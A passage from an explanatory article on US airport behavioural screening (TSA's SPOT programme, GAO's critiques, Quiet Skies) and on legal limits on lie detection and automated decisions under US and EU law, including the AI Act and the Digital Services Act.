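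DHS rejected the recommendation to limit funding. It said that GAO had ignored unpublished research and that laboratory findings about lies don't apply to airports. It also said the officers were looking for fear and stress, not trying to identify liars or terrorists directly. GAO answered that it had reviewed the studies DHS provided, that some of the published research concerned serious cases such as murder, and that TSA had described the aim in its own plans as finding people who intend harm. DHS was right that low-stakes experiments are an uncertain guide to how suicide attackers behave, but after ten years it had no sound evidence from airports to use instead.

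Congress later withheld $25 million from TSA until it reported on the evidence. TSA shortened its list of signs from 94 to 36 and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 175 of the sources provided no valid evidence for those signs, and that 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and presentations. The other three sources supported eight of the 36 signs. TSA ended the separate programme in the 2017 financial year and moved about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening, according to GAO.

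Surveillance of passengers continued in another form under Quiet Skies, a programme in which undercover air marshals watched selected travellers and noted, for example, how close they stood to the boarding area, according to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*. The Denver Gazette's *DHS shutters TSA Quiet Skies Program that let government surveil airline passengers* (2025) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the programme in June 2025 and asked Congress to investigate whether earlier administrations had used it for political purposes.

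### Legal limits on screening

Behavioural screening continued in the United States after SPOT ended. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) states that ordinary TSA screeners could still refer passengers who showed signs of stress, fear or deception. TSA policy prohibited them from selecting people by race or ethnicity, but the agency's seven oversight checklists didn't tell supervisors to look for such profiling. From October 2015 to February 2018, a TSA office reviewed 2,059 civil-rights complaints about screening in general and found signs of possible discrimination or unprofessional conduct in 1,066 of them.

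US law restricts lie detector tests more tightly in private companies than in government. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prevents most private employers from requiring the tests, with exceptions for some security and drug companies and for some theft investigations. It doesn't apply to government employers, so federal agencies can still screen their own staff for spies.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It also prohibits systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes AI lie detectors for police or border authorities as high-risk rather than banning them outright, so they must meet requirements for accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

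European law also affects how forums ban people. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person can generally object to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The Digital Services Act requires sites to give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their rules, and larger platforms can't leave the user's complaint entirely to software.
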